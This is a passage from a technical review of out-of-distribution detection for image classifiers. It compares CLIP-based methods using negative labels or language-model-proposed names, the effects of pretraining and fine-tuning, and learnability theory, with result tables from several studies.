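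Softmax helps because outliers tend to be about equally similar to all the known names. With ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution data, the highest similarity alone accepted 69.1% of the outliers at the usual 95% threshold, while the softmax score accepted 42.7%. Ming and colleagues also prove that softmax can't do worse than the highest similarity if outliers behave this way and the temperature, which divides the similarities, is high enough.

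Their check of that condition is less convincing. For one pair of datasets, they calculate that the temperature must exceed 0.65, and they use 1. The calculation relies on a threshold rounded to 0.011, and a threshold of 0.0105 would raise that minimum to about 1.25, above the value they use. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

Papers don't always mean the same thing when they call methods like this "zero-shot". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), a survey, counts a method as zero-shot if it uses no in-distribution images, even if it trains on other data. *NegRefine* (2025) also rules out tuning the text prompts on training data. Under either definition, setting the threshold still requires some in-distribution images.

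### Thousands of unrelated words

Jiang and colleagues replace the true outlier names with a long list of words that have little to do with the known classes. Their method, NegLabel, prepares the list once and then scores each image in about a millisecond:

1. Take tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from the WordNet dictionary and compute their text vectors.
2. Measure how far each word is from every known name. Rank the words by the 5th percentile of these distances, which is close to the distance from the nearest known name but less sensitive to one odd class.
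3. Keep the 10,000 words that are farthest away.
4. Divide them into 100 groups of 100. Within each group, compute the summed probability of the known names, then average the 100 results.

The words can help without naming the outlier, as long as they match outliers slightly more often than they match in-distribution images. Suppose an in-distribution image has a 1% chance of matching each word and an outlier has a 2% chance. With 100 words, they average 1 and 2 matches, and random variation of about one match hides the difference. With 10,000 words, they average 100 and 200 matches, and the random variation is only about 10 to 14. This simplified version of Jiang and colleagues' theoretical argument assumes that the words are independent. Real words are not, so adding more eventually stops helping.

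The NegLabel experiments show the same limit. The method accepted 26.6% of the outliers with 5,000 words, 25.4% with 10,000 and 31.7% with 50,000. Choosing 10,000 words at random gave 34.7%, still better than using no outlier words. But with only 100 words, choosing at random gave 45.0%, while choosing those farthest from the known classes gave 99.2%, probably because words that far away are also far from the outliers.

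Because the score is averaged over 100 groups, an unrelated word that happens to fit an in-distribution image lowers the score in only one of them. But averaging also weakens a correct match. If "horse" were on the list and no other word fitted a photograph of a horse, the other 99 groups would still give the known classes nearly all the probability. The method therefore depends on outliers partly matching many words.

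NegLabel also handled covariate shift much better than a detector using only the known names. When Jiang and colleagues used drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects as the in-distribution images, NegLabel accepted 20.6% of the outliers, against 76.7% with known names only. They explain that NegLabel adds up the probabilities of all known names, so confusing one known class with another does little harm. But they set the threshold on the renditions, so this doesn't show how many drawings a detector would reject if its threshold came from photographs.

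### Names proposed by a language model

Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ask a language model to guess the outliers. For near outliers, their method, EOE, gives GPT-3.5 each known class and asks for categories that look similar but belong to a different group. For far outliers, it asks for 500 classes that resemble the broad categories in the data. With p for the softmax probabilities over all the names, the score is

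$$S(x)=\max_{\text{known}}p_i-0.25\,\max_{\text{proposed}}p_k$$

The proposed names can help even when they don't match the actual outliers. In one test, GPT-3.5 suggested "submarine", and pictures of steam locomotives matched that name better than they matched any known class, so the detector could flag them. Asking for classes that look different, or for arbitrary ones, worked less well.

The prompts require some knowledge of the outliers, because the builder has to choose between versions for near outliers, far outliers, and different species or models of the same kind of thing. Cao and colleagues report that using the far-outlier prompt everywhere still beat using only the names of the known classes in most cases.

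Wrong guesses can also make detection worse. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, the proposed names raised the share of SVHN house numbers accepted as in-distribution from 64.5% to 68.5%. Fort and colleagues had reached an AUROC of 99.7% on the same pair of datasets using only the word "number".

### Learned prompts

A learned prompt replaces the words of a phrase with trainable vectors. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), another survey, describes two methods that use learned prompts to represent negations such as "not a camel" directly. NegPrompt learns several negative prompts for each known class from in-distribution data alone. CLIPN learns a "no" prompt together with a second text network. It doesn't need images of the known classes, but its extra training uses a large separate collection of captioned images.

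The table below compares the methods with ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution data. All the methods use the same base-size CLIP vision transformer, and each number is the share of outliers the method accepts. The last row uses the true names of the outlier classes, which Cao and colleagues tested to see how much the results could improve with better names.

| Names or prompts added | iNaturalist plants | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
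|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 37.6% | 44.7% | 57.8% | 42.7% |
| Learned "no" prompts (CLIPN) | 23.9% | 26.2% | 33.5% | 40.8% | 31.1% |
| Names from GPT-3.5 (EOE) | 12.3% | 20.4% | 30.2% | 57.5% | 30.1% |
| 10,000 WordNet words (NegLabel) | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 25.4% |
| True outlier names | not given | not given | 13.2% | 24.3% | not given |

NegLabel's 1.9% on plants is about as good as a result can be, since roughly 2.5% of those images contain an ImageNet-1k object. This set was probably so easy for NegLabel because WordNet has many plant names and ImageNet-1k has few plant classes.

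The other columns are harder to interpret. Bitterwolf and colleagues estimated that about 60% of the Places images contain an ImageNet-1k object, so a detector that accepted those images would score about 57%. If the images are similar, a result of 13.2% means that CLIP, when given the names of scenes, labels many pictures by their setting instead of by the familiar objects in them.

With CLIP, Zhao and colleagues' 2025 mixture of experts accepted 20.0% of the outliers in the same four sets, but it needs labelled training images.

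Two newer methods apply negative names in other situations. *ClusterMine* (2025) starts from in-distribution images without class names and finds both the known and the negative names in a large body of text. *NegAS* (2026) uses negative names for object detection, where the system must also locate each object. It gets candidate negative names from a language model and compares each with all the known names.

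### Near outliers and cleaned test sets

Names help much less when the outliers resemble the known classes. The results below, from Cao and colleagues and again with base-size CLIP, show the share of outliers accepted. In the rows with a single subject, half of the classes are known and half are outliers.

| Known classes and outliers | Known names only | Names from GPT-3.5 | True outlier names |
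|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ImageNet classes, 20 similar ones as outliers | 5.0% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| The same 20 classes, the 10 as outliers | 17.4% | 13.9% | 0.2% |
| Dishes of food | 43.4% | 38.0% | 11.3% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 63.9% | 52.6% | 29.2% |
| Car models | 84.0% | 76.8% | 58.3% |
| Bird species | 83.6% | 74.7% | 61.2% |
| ImageNet-1k, NINCO as outliers | 79.4% | 73.6% | not given |
| ImageNet-1k, SSB-hard as outliers | 88.7% | 86.0% | not given |

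The first two rows are easy tests, although their outliers count as near. Their pairs include horse and zebra, and dog and wolf, which CLIP can usually tell apart when given both names. NegLabel also did well on these two tests, accepting 5.1% and 4.6% of the outliers. When Jiang and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as the known classes and the ten classes as outliers, NegLabel accepted 40.2% of the outliers.

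On the cleaned NINCO set, EOE accepted almost three quarters of the outliers, and contamination can't explain that result. Müller and Hein's base-size CLIP, fine-tuned on labelled images, accepted only 35.8% of the same set. The low error rates on plants and scenes are therefore a poor guide to error rates on unfamiliar animals.

The table also suggests how much a better language model could help. For dishes of food, the true names cut the error from 38.0% to 11.3%, so better guesses might help considerably. For birds, 61.2% of the outliers were still accepted even with the true names. The dataset includes about 20 kinds of sparrow, and correct names can't help much if CLIP doesn't match each picture to the right one.

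Detection can also suffer when an outlier name is too close to a known one. Suppose "sea lion" is a known class and the builder adds "fur seal" as an outlier name. A photograph of a sea lion might have similarities of 0.30 and 0.29 to the two names, which gives the known class a share of 73%. A fur seal with the similarities reversed gives it 27%. The sea lion still scores higher, but an error of 0.01 in each similarity is enough to reverse the order, and the threshold has to be low enough to accept most sea lions. Cao and colleagues had this problem with the 20 ImageNet classes and removed any proposed name whose text vector had a cosine similarity above 0.85 to a known name. NegLabel avoids it by choosing words distant from the known names, but this excludes the names of the nearest outliers.

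### What happens when CLIP trains on images

Anyone with labelled images can train a new last layer on CLIP's frozen features. Ming and colleagues did this for ImageNet-1k and found that how well the model detected outliers depended on which score they used.

| Method | Base-size CLIP | Large CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Known names only | 42.7% | 38.2% |
| Trained last layer, MSP | 59.9% | 53.7% |
| Trained last layer, energy | 35.9% | 29.4% |

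They emphasise that known names did better than the trained layer with MSP. With the energy score, however, the same layer accepted fewer outliers than the known names did. It also raised the large model's accuracy from 73.3% to 84.1%, so using names alone means lower accuracy even when detection is good.

Training more of the network didn't help on these outlier sets. Jiang and colleagues trained the last two blocks of the base-size image network as well as a new last layer. The best of eight scores and training methods accepted 37.9% of the outliers, compared with 25.4% for NegLabel on the unchanged model. Adaloglou and colleagues compared fine-tuning with training only the last layer on larger CLIP models. For one with over 600 million parameters in its image network, training only the last layer gave an average AUROC 7.3 points higher than fine-tuning over five ImageNet tests.

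Adaloglou and colleagues also propose a way to use unlabeled training images. CLIP assigns each image the best-matching class name, and the builder trains a last layer on these labels. On the same five tests, this beat Ming and colleagues' method by 1.8 points of AUROC with that model and by 3.4 points with a larger one. The method requires a list of class names and a collection of images, but nobody has to match them by hand.

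Fine-tuning can introduce a weakness if the training images contain shortcuts. Ming and colleagues tested CLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The outliers had the same backgrounds but no birds, such as a boat on water. A CLIP model fine-tuned on Waterbirds accepted 39.6% of the outliers with MSP, while CLIP without fine-tuning, given the names of the known classes, accepted 5.9%.

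### Outliers without a useful name

Some outliers have no name to add. Nobody can list undiscovered bacteria, and a scratched lens or a new kind of manufacturing defect may not match any phrase CLIP learned from captions. Specialised known classes cause a related problem, because the language model can't suggest similar ones if it doesn't recognise them. Cao and colleagues recommend asking the model whether it recognises the known classes, and using only their names if it doesn't.

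Suitable names exist for textures, but GPT-3.5 did not suggest them. Its names reduced the share of texture images accepted only from 57.8% to 57.5%, while the true names reduced it to 24.3%. GPT-3.5 probably missed them because the prompt asks for classes of things, whereas the correct names describe patterns, such as "striped". NegLabel's list includes adjectives, which may be why it did better.

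Names also give no protection against someone who deliberately alters an image. Adaloglou and colleagues changed outlier images so that their CLIP vectors resembled those of in-distribution images. The changes were invisible to people, but they lowered the AUROC from 86.2% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing, for a CLIP model trained on two billion captioned images. Any score that compares those image vectors with text would have the same problem.

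### Asking a multimodal language model

A more direct approach is to use a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text. The builder can show it a picture with the list of known classes and ask whether any of them applies. The wording of the question can also define what counts as an outlier. For the photograph of a flying fox near some oranges, the correct answer depends on whether the builder asks about the main animal or about any object in the picture.

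With only a yes-or-no answer, the builder can't adjust a threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution images. The probability the model assigns to "yes" could serve as a score, but it needs testing first. In Liu and colleagues' text experiments, the probabilities that LLaMA gave to class names before fine-tuning identified outliers poorly.

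## Whether pretraining replaces outlier data

The argument that pretraining makes outlier data unnecessary has three premises:

1. Broad pretraining gives a network features that separate even classes the task never labels.
2. Scores that use these features without any outliers beat older methods that trained on outliers.
3. Nobody can list in advance the outliers that a deployed system will receive, so any collection of them is incomplete.

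Fort and colleagues illustrate the claim about features with a plot of sunflowers and turtles, which are CIFAR-100 classes, and automobiles, which serve as outliers. In a small convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-100, the groups overlap and the automobiles have low Mahalanobis distances. In a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the groups are already separate before fine-tuning, but the distances don't yet single out the automobiles. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the automobiles have high distances. Fine-tuning therefore allowed the Mahalanobis score to detect a separation that pretraining had already produced.

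The comparison with older methods is weaker evidence that pretraining replaces outlier data. The 85% record that Fort and colleagues raised to 96% was set by a 2020 method, which they don't describe as trained on outliers. In the road-scene results mentioned earlier, the best method without outliers came close to the one with outliers but didn't beat it. A new network that beats an older one might also still benefit from outliers. A few outlier images improved detection on Fort and colleagues' network, although those images came from the test classes. They say they tried this because some applications need very reliable detection, and teams working on them are willing to collect a handful of outliers.

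Listing outliers in advance is impossible for a website that accepts any picture, but a clinic can name many of the conditions its classifier doesn't cover, as in Roy and colleagues' dermatology study. An incomplete list can still be useful if the outliers on it are common or dangerous.

### Test outliers in the pretraining data

Pretraining can include images of outlier classes, even if the person who fine-tunes the network never collected any. When CIFAR-10 is the outlier set, for example, ImageNet-21k has categories for its kinds of animal and vehicle, including sorrel horses, tree frogs and container ships. SSB-hard, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD come entirely from ImageNet-21k, and NINCO's species and dishes may also have categories there.

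To measure the effect cleanly, researchers would have to remove the test categories from the pretraining data, pretrain again and compare the results. Fort and colleagues and Müller and Hein all used public pretrained networks, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement depends on the overlap.

Overlap between the pretraining classes and the outliers is also different from outlier exposure. A network learns to tell a horse from a camel from the ImageNet-21k labels, but those labels don't mark the horse as something a later classifier should reject. Pretraining can therefore remove the need to collect outlier images, but someone still has to decide what counts as an outlier.

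### Familiar outliers can be harder to detect

In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that whether pretraining on similar images helps a network detect an outlier depends on the pretraining method. They call an outlier familiar if it resembles the pretraining data in both class and appearance.

Their networks were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, some with labels and some without. The researchers froze each network and trained only a new last layer on the task's own classes. The familiar outliers were new images from 30 of the ImageNet classes used in pretraining. The table gives results with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and MSP as the score. SwAV, MoCo v2, iBOT and DINO are methods of pretraining without labels.

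| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, familiar outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | labels | 73.8% | 73.9% | 80.0% |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 76.3% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v2 | 71.9% | 69.2% | 49.2% |
| Small vision transformer | labels | 75.7% | 75.7% | 89.5% |
| Small vision transformer | iBOT | 78.5% | 74.4% | 55.5% |
| Small vision transformer | DINO | 76.5% | 73.3% | 56.6% |

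The iBOT transformer was the most accurate classifier in the table, but it was only slightly better than guessing at detecting familiar outliers. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how pretraining arranges the features. Pretraining with labels pulls images of the same class together, so a class that is not part of the new task still forms a compact group away from the known classes. Pretraining without labels, as in iBOT, leaves the images of a class more scattered, and some land where the new last layer is confident.

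CLIP had the same weakness. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, a base-size CLIP transformer classified more accurately than one pretrained with ImageNet labels (82.4% against 80.3%). But its AUROC on the familiar outliers was 68.0%, compared with 93.4% for the ImageNet model. A version of CLIP pretrained on a larger dataset reached an AUROC of 73.5%.

Switching the score to nearest neighbours on the frozen features largely solved the problem, giving an AUROC of at least 99.9% for every network in the table. That figure overstates the improvement, because the score may partly have separated blurred images from sharp ones. CIFAR images are tiny and look blurred when enlarged, while the ImageNet outliers are sharp. A fairer test used Caltech-101, a set of ordinary object photographs, as the in-distribution data. In that test, the new score raised the MoCo v2 network's AUROC from 85.4%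 to 96.4%, and the label-pretrained transformer's stayed at 98.6%.

Image resolution also affects how one reads the CIFAR-10 column. Miyai and colleagues count CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar because of its low resolution, even though ImageNet includes many of the same kinds of object. Under their definition, Fort and colleagues' main test contains no familiar outliers, although almost all of its outliers would count as familiar if judged by class alone.

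One defense of tests that overlap with the pretraining data is that a deployed model has the same broad coverage. If pretraining included most everyday objects, most everyday outliers in deployment will also resemble the pretraining data. Miyai and colleagues make a similar point about web applications, where users may upload the kinds of images found in pretraining collections.

This reply is reasonable for photographs of common things, but it doesn't cover a newly discovered bacterium or a new manufacturing defect. A builder who expects such inputs needs to include unfamiliar outliers in the test as well. ImageNet-21k's categories are public, so a builder can easily check whether they include a particular outlier. Outside builders can't do this for a network pretrained on JFT, Google's private collection.

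### Retina scans

Retinal scans look very different from the photographs in general pretraining collections. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned their largest vision models to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, which can damage eyesight, and compared them with the best published results for ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch. The "country shift" test uses scans from different equipment and a different patient population.

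Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct diagnosis, so lower is better.

| Model | Pretraining data | Accuracy, original source | Accuracy, country shift | Log loss, original source | Log loss, country shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 ensemble | none | 91.6% | 87.6% | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Single ResNet-50 | none | 90.9% | 86.8% | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| Vision transformer | JFT | 88.7% | 85.5% | 0.30 | 0.49 |
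| Vision transformer | ImageNet-21k | 89.8% | 87.2% | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Plex | JFT | 90.0% | 88.8% | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Plex | ImageNet-21k | 89.8% | 88.4% | 0.28 | 0.44 |

On scans from the original source, even a single ResNet-50 trained from scratch was more accurate than every pretrained model. Tran and colleagues suggest that retina scans are too unlike the pretraining images for the learned features to help.

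Under country shift, Plex was instead more accurate than the ensemble. Pretraining alone doesn't explain this, because the JFT transformer without Plex's additions was still less accurate than a single ResNet-50. The improvement in log loss was more consistent. A log loss of 0.92 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct diagnosis, and 0.45 corresponds to 64%. Since the ensemble was right 87.6% of the time, it must have been very confident in some of its mistakes.

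Tran and colleagues also tested what happens when models pretrained on ImageNet-21k pass uncertain scans to a doctor. They ranked the scans by the entropy of the model's prediction, removed those with the highest entropy and measured accuracy on the rest. If high entropy marks the scans a model is likely to get wrong, accuracy should keep rising as more scans are removed. It did on scans from the original source, but under country shift it stopped rising steadily for every model past a certain rejection rate. Averaged over all rejection rates, Plex's accuracy was 96.3% on the original source and 90.4% under country shift.

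In a separate test, the training data left out the more severe stages of the disease, and the test scans showed only those stages. Accuracy rose normally as more scans were rejected, and Plex averaged 96.9%, compared with 95.4% on the stages in its training data. The classifier chooses between two diagnoses, so a severe case still has a correct answer, and severe disease may be easier to recognise. The test doesn't show whether Plex would flag an eye disease that fits neither diagnosis.

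These retina tests don't measure outlier detection directly, but they are evidence against the first premise. General pretraining gave the network no better features for separating the retina classes than training from scratch, so there is less reason to expect those features to separate classes the task leaves out. Tran and colleagues saw a similar pattern across their image datasets. Results tended to be worse on images unlike the pretraining photographs, such as satellite images and tissue samples, and had no clear relation to the amount of fine-tuning data.

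### Training on a single domain

Fine-tuning can remove the features a detector needs, even from a network that starts with good ones. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, using datasets whose classes all share one visual style, such as microscope images of tissue or satellite images of land.

Suppose two numbers describe each image. The first is −1 for one tissue type and 1 for the other. The second describes the general look of the image and is always 0 in the training data. A classifier needs only the first number, so weight decay pushes the unused weights on the second towards zero. A photograph of a street might have the values (1, 50). Once the network ignores the second number, the photograph has the same feature as an image of the second tissue type, and no score based on that feature can distinguish them.

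Yang and colleagues measure how many directions the features really use. With λ̂_i for the share of the total variance in direction i, the effective rank is

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i\hat\lambda_i\log\hat\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

The effective rank is 2 when two directions each hold half of the variance, and 1.38 when one holds 90% and the other 10%. After ordinary training of a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, the effective rank on six of the eight datasets was close to the number of classes, which ranged from four to 67. On the other two, photographs of rocks and of rubbish, images within a class vary more, and the effective rank was at least 13 times the number of classes.

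The researchers withheld about a third of the classes in each dataset and used them as near outliers. The far outliers were images from other domains, including digits, textures, scenes and chest X-rays. The table gives the share of in-distribution images that a detector rejects at the threshold that catches 95% of the outliers, averaged over the eight datasets, so lower is better. All the networks had general pretraining, which for ResNet-50 was on ImageNet.

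| Network | Score | Outliers from other domains | Withheld classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | MSP | 51.3% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | MSP | 52.5% | 73.0% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2, frozen | Mahalanobis | 1.1% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 with teacher | Mahalanobis | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| DINOv2 with teacher | ViM | 22.2% | 59.1% |

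Frozen DINOv2 detected images from other domains almost perfectly, but it did much worse after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helped with the withheld classes, but even the best detectors in the table would reject 59% of ordinary images to catch 95% of the outliers. In Zhao and colleagues' test, fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet-1k, which contains many visual styles, made little overall difference, so the harm from fine-tuning seems to depend on how narrow the training images are.

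The last two rows of the table use a method that tries to preserve the missing directions:

1. Compute the frozen DINOv2 features of each training image. This frozen network is the teacher.
2. Remove the directions that separate the class averages, leaving a remainder that describes other aspects of the image.
3. Train the classifier as usual, with an additional output that predicts the direction of this remainder.
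4. Discard the teacher and the additional output after training.

The method uses no outliers and adds no computation when the detector runs. It helped ResNet-50 more than DINOv2, probably because a DINOv2 teacher has less to add to another DINOv2 network. Classification accuracy usually stayed about the same, but it fell by 4.1 points on yoga poses.

Yang and colleagues also propose a theory that both nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance fail because the feature vectors of outliers, like those of ordinary images, lie almost entirely along the class directions. Their measurements fit this theory only partly and show that some of the signal survives fine-tuning. Outliers usually had more of their feature vector outside the class directions than ordinary images did, and Mahalanobis distance made half as many false alarms as MSP on other domains.

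### What theory says about learning without outliers

Theory can't predict how well a particular pretrained network will do, but it can identify what a detector must assume if it learns from in-distribution data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study this for sets of possible situations. Each situation D combines a source of in-distribution data with a source of outliers. The risk R_D(h) of a rule h is its average loss on a mixture of the two. Detection is learnable for a set of situations if one algorithm A, given n in-distribution examples S, satisfies

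$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[R_D(A(S))-\inf_h R_D(h)\Bigr]\le\varepsilon(n),\qquad \varepsilon(n)\to 0$$

for every D in the set. In other words, with enough in-distribution data the algorithm gets as close as one likes to the best available rule, whichever of the possible outliers appears.

Without restrictions on what the in-distribution data and outliers can be, no method can guarantee learning the best detector from in-distribution data alone. Suppose some outliers look exactly like in-distribution images. A detector that accepts these images will wrongly accept the outliers, and one that rejects them will wrongly reject the in-distribution images. The better choice depends on how common the outliers are, which can't be determined from the training data.

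Assuming that in-distribution data and outliers never overlap isn't enough either. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and the same training set could occur in one situation where a gap contains more in-distribution images and another where it contains outliers. Fang and colleagues prove that this assumption doesn't guarantee that detection can be learned by a broad class of detectors that includes typical neural networks. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves the same without any limit on the type of detector, even if each situation may require a different amount of data.

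Some additional assumptions make detection learnable. The table summarises Garov and Chaudhuri's results. The last column shows whether one can know in advance how much data is enough for every situation.

| Assumption | Learnable | Amount of data known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | no | no |
| Outliers are farther than τ from all in-distribution inputs | yes | yes, if the in-distribution region has a limited size |
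| No overlap, and one of the two sources has a smoothly varying density | yes | yes, if the in-distribution region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the in-distribution region has no dents or holes | no, in two or more dimensions | no |
| The same, and the in-distribution source has a density | yes | no |

The minimum-distance assumption is the closest to how detectors work in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri's general algorithm accepts an input only if it can't be an outlier in any situation consistent with the training data. With a minimum distance τ, only inputs farther than τ from every training example could be outliers, so the algorithm accepts all the others. This is equivalent to using the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and τ as the threshold.

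The guarantee may require far too much data for a real network. Splitting each of 768 feature directions in half gives 2⁷⁶⁸ (about 10²³¹) cells, and a worst-case guarantee could need examples in all of them. Real features occupy far fewer directions, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors succeed because real data and benchmarks are easier than the worst case.

Fang and colleagues also consider builders who have only a finite number of in-distribution datasets. If the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each dataset has a single rule that comes close to the lowest possible risk on both that dataset and every outlier source that might accompany it. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

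These results show that a builder must know something about the outliers, such as how far they lie from the in-distribution data, but they don't prove that the builder must train on them. Pretraining helps by producing features in which many outliers lie far from that data. But the builder can't tell from in-distribution images whether the unfamiliar fur seals are among those outliers.

### When each use of outlier data can be dropped

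Outliers are often unnecessary in training if the inputs are everyday photographs, the network has broad pretraining, and a distance-based score already misses few enough outliers for the application. They are worth adding when the same outlier keeps appearing or when the new classes differ from the known ones only in specialised details, like the withheld tissue types. Roy and colleagues' results on skin conditions suggest that outliers from the same specialised field can then help detect new conditions too.

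A specialised system may still not need outlier training data to detect inputs from other domains. A builder could require each image to pass two checks, one based on frozen DINOv2 and one based on the fine-tuned classifier. If each check accepts 97.5% of in-distribution images, both together accept at least 95%. This requires an additional run through DINOv2 for each image.

Choosing a model and a score requires comparing detectors on some form of outlier, but a builder doesn't have to collect outliers to do this. Unit tests are easy to generate, and withheld classes can serve as near outliers, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The builder trains the candidate networks without those classes, chooses the best combination of network and score, and then retrains that network on all the classes. Repeating this with different withheld classes makes the choice less dependent on any one group.

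A comparison on withheld classes works best if the expected outliers resemble those classes. Published results can replace it only if they cover the same trained network, the same score and similar data. The exact network matters because a small change in the learning rate made Mahalanobis distance fail most unit tests in Müller and Hein's models.

Pretraining can reduce the number of outliers a detector misses, but measuring how many it still misses requires testing the finished detector on real ones. The test set can be small. If the detector accepts 20% of 300 independently collected outliers, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. If it accepts none of the 300, the true rate is probably below 1% for outliers of that kind, so the test images should cover the classes that are most likely to appear or would do the most harm. The test can be skipped if missed outliers do no harm,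 or if a person checks every result and can recognise them.
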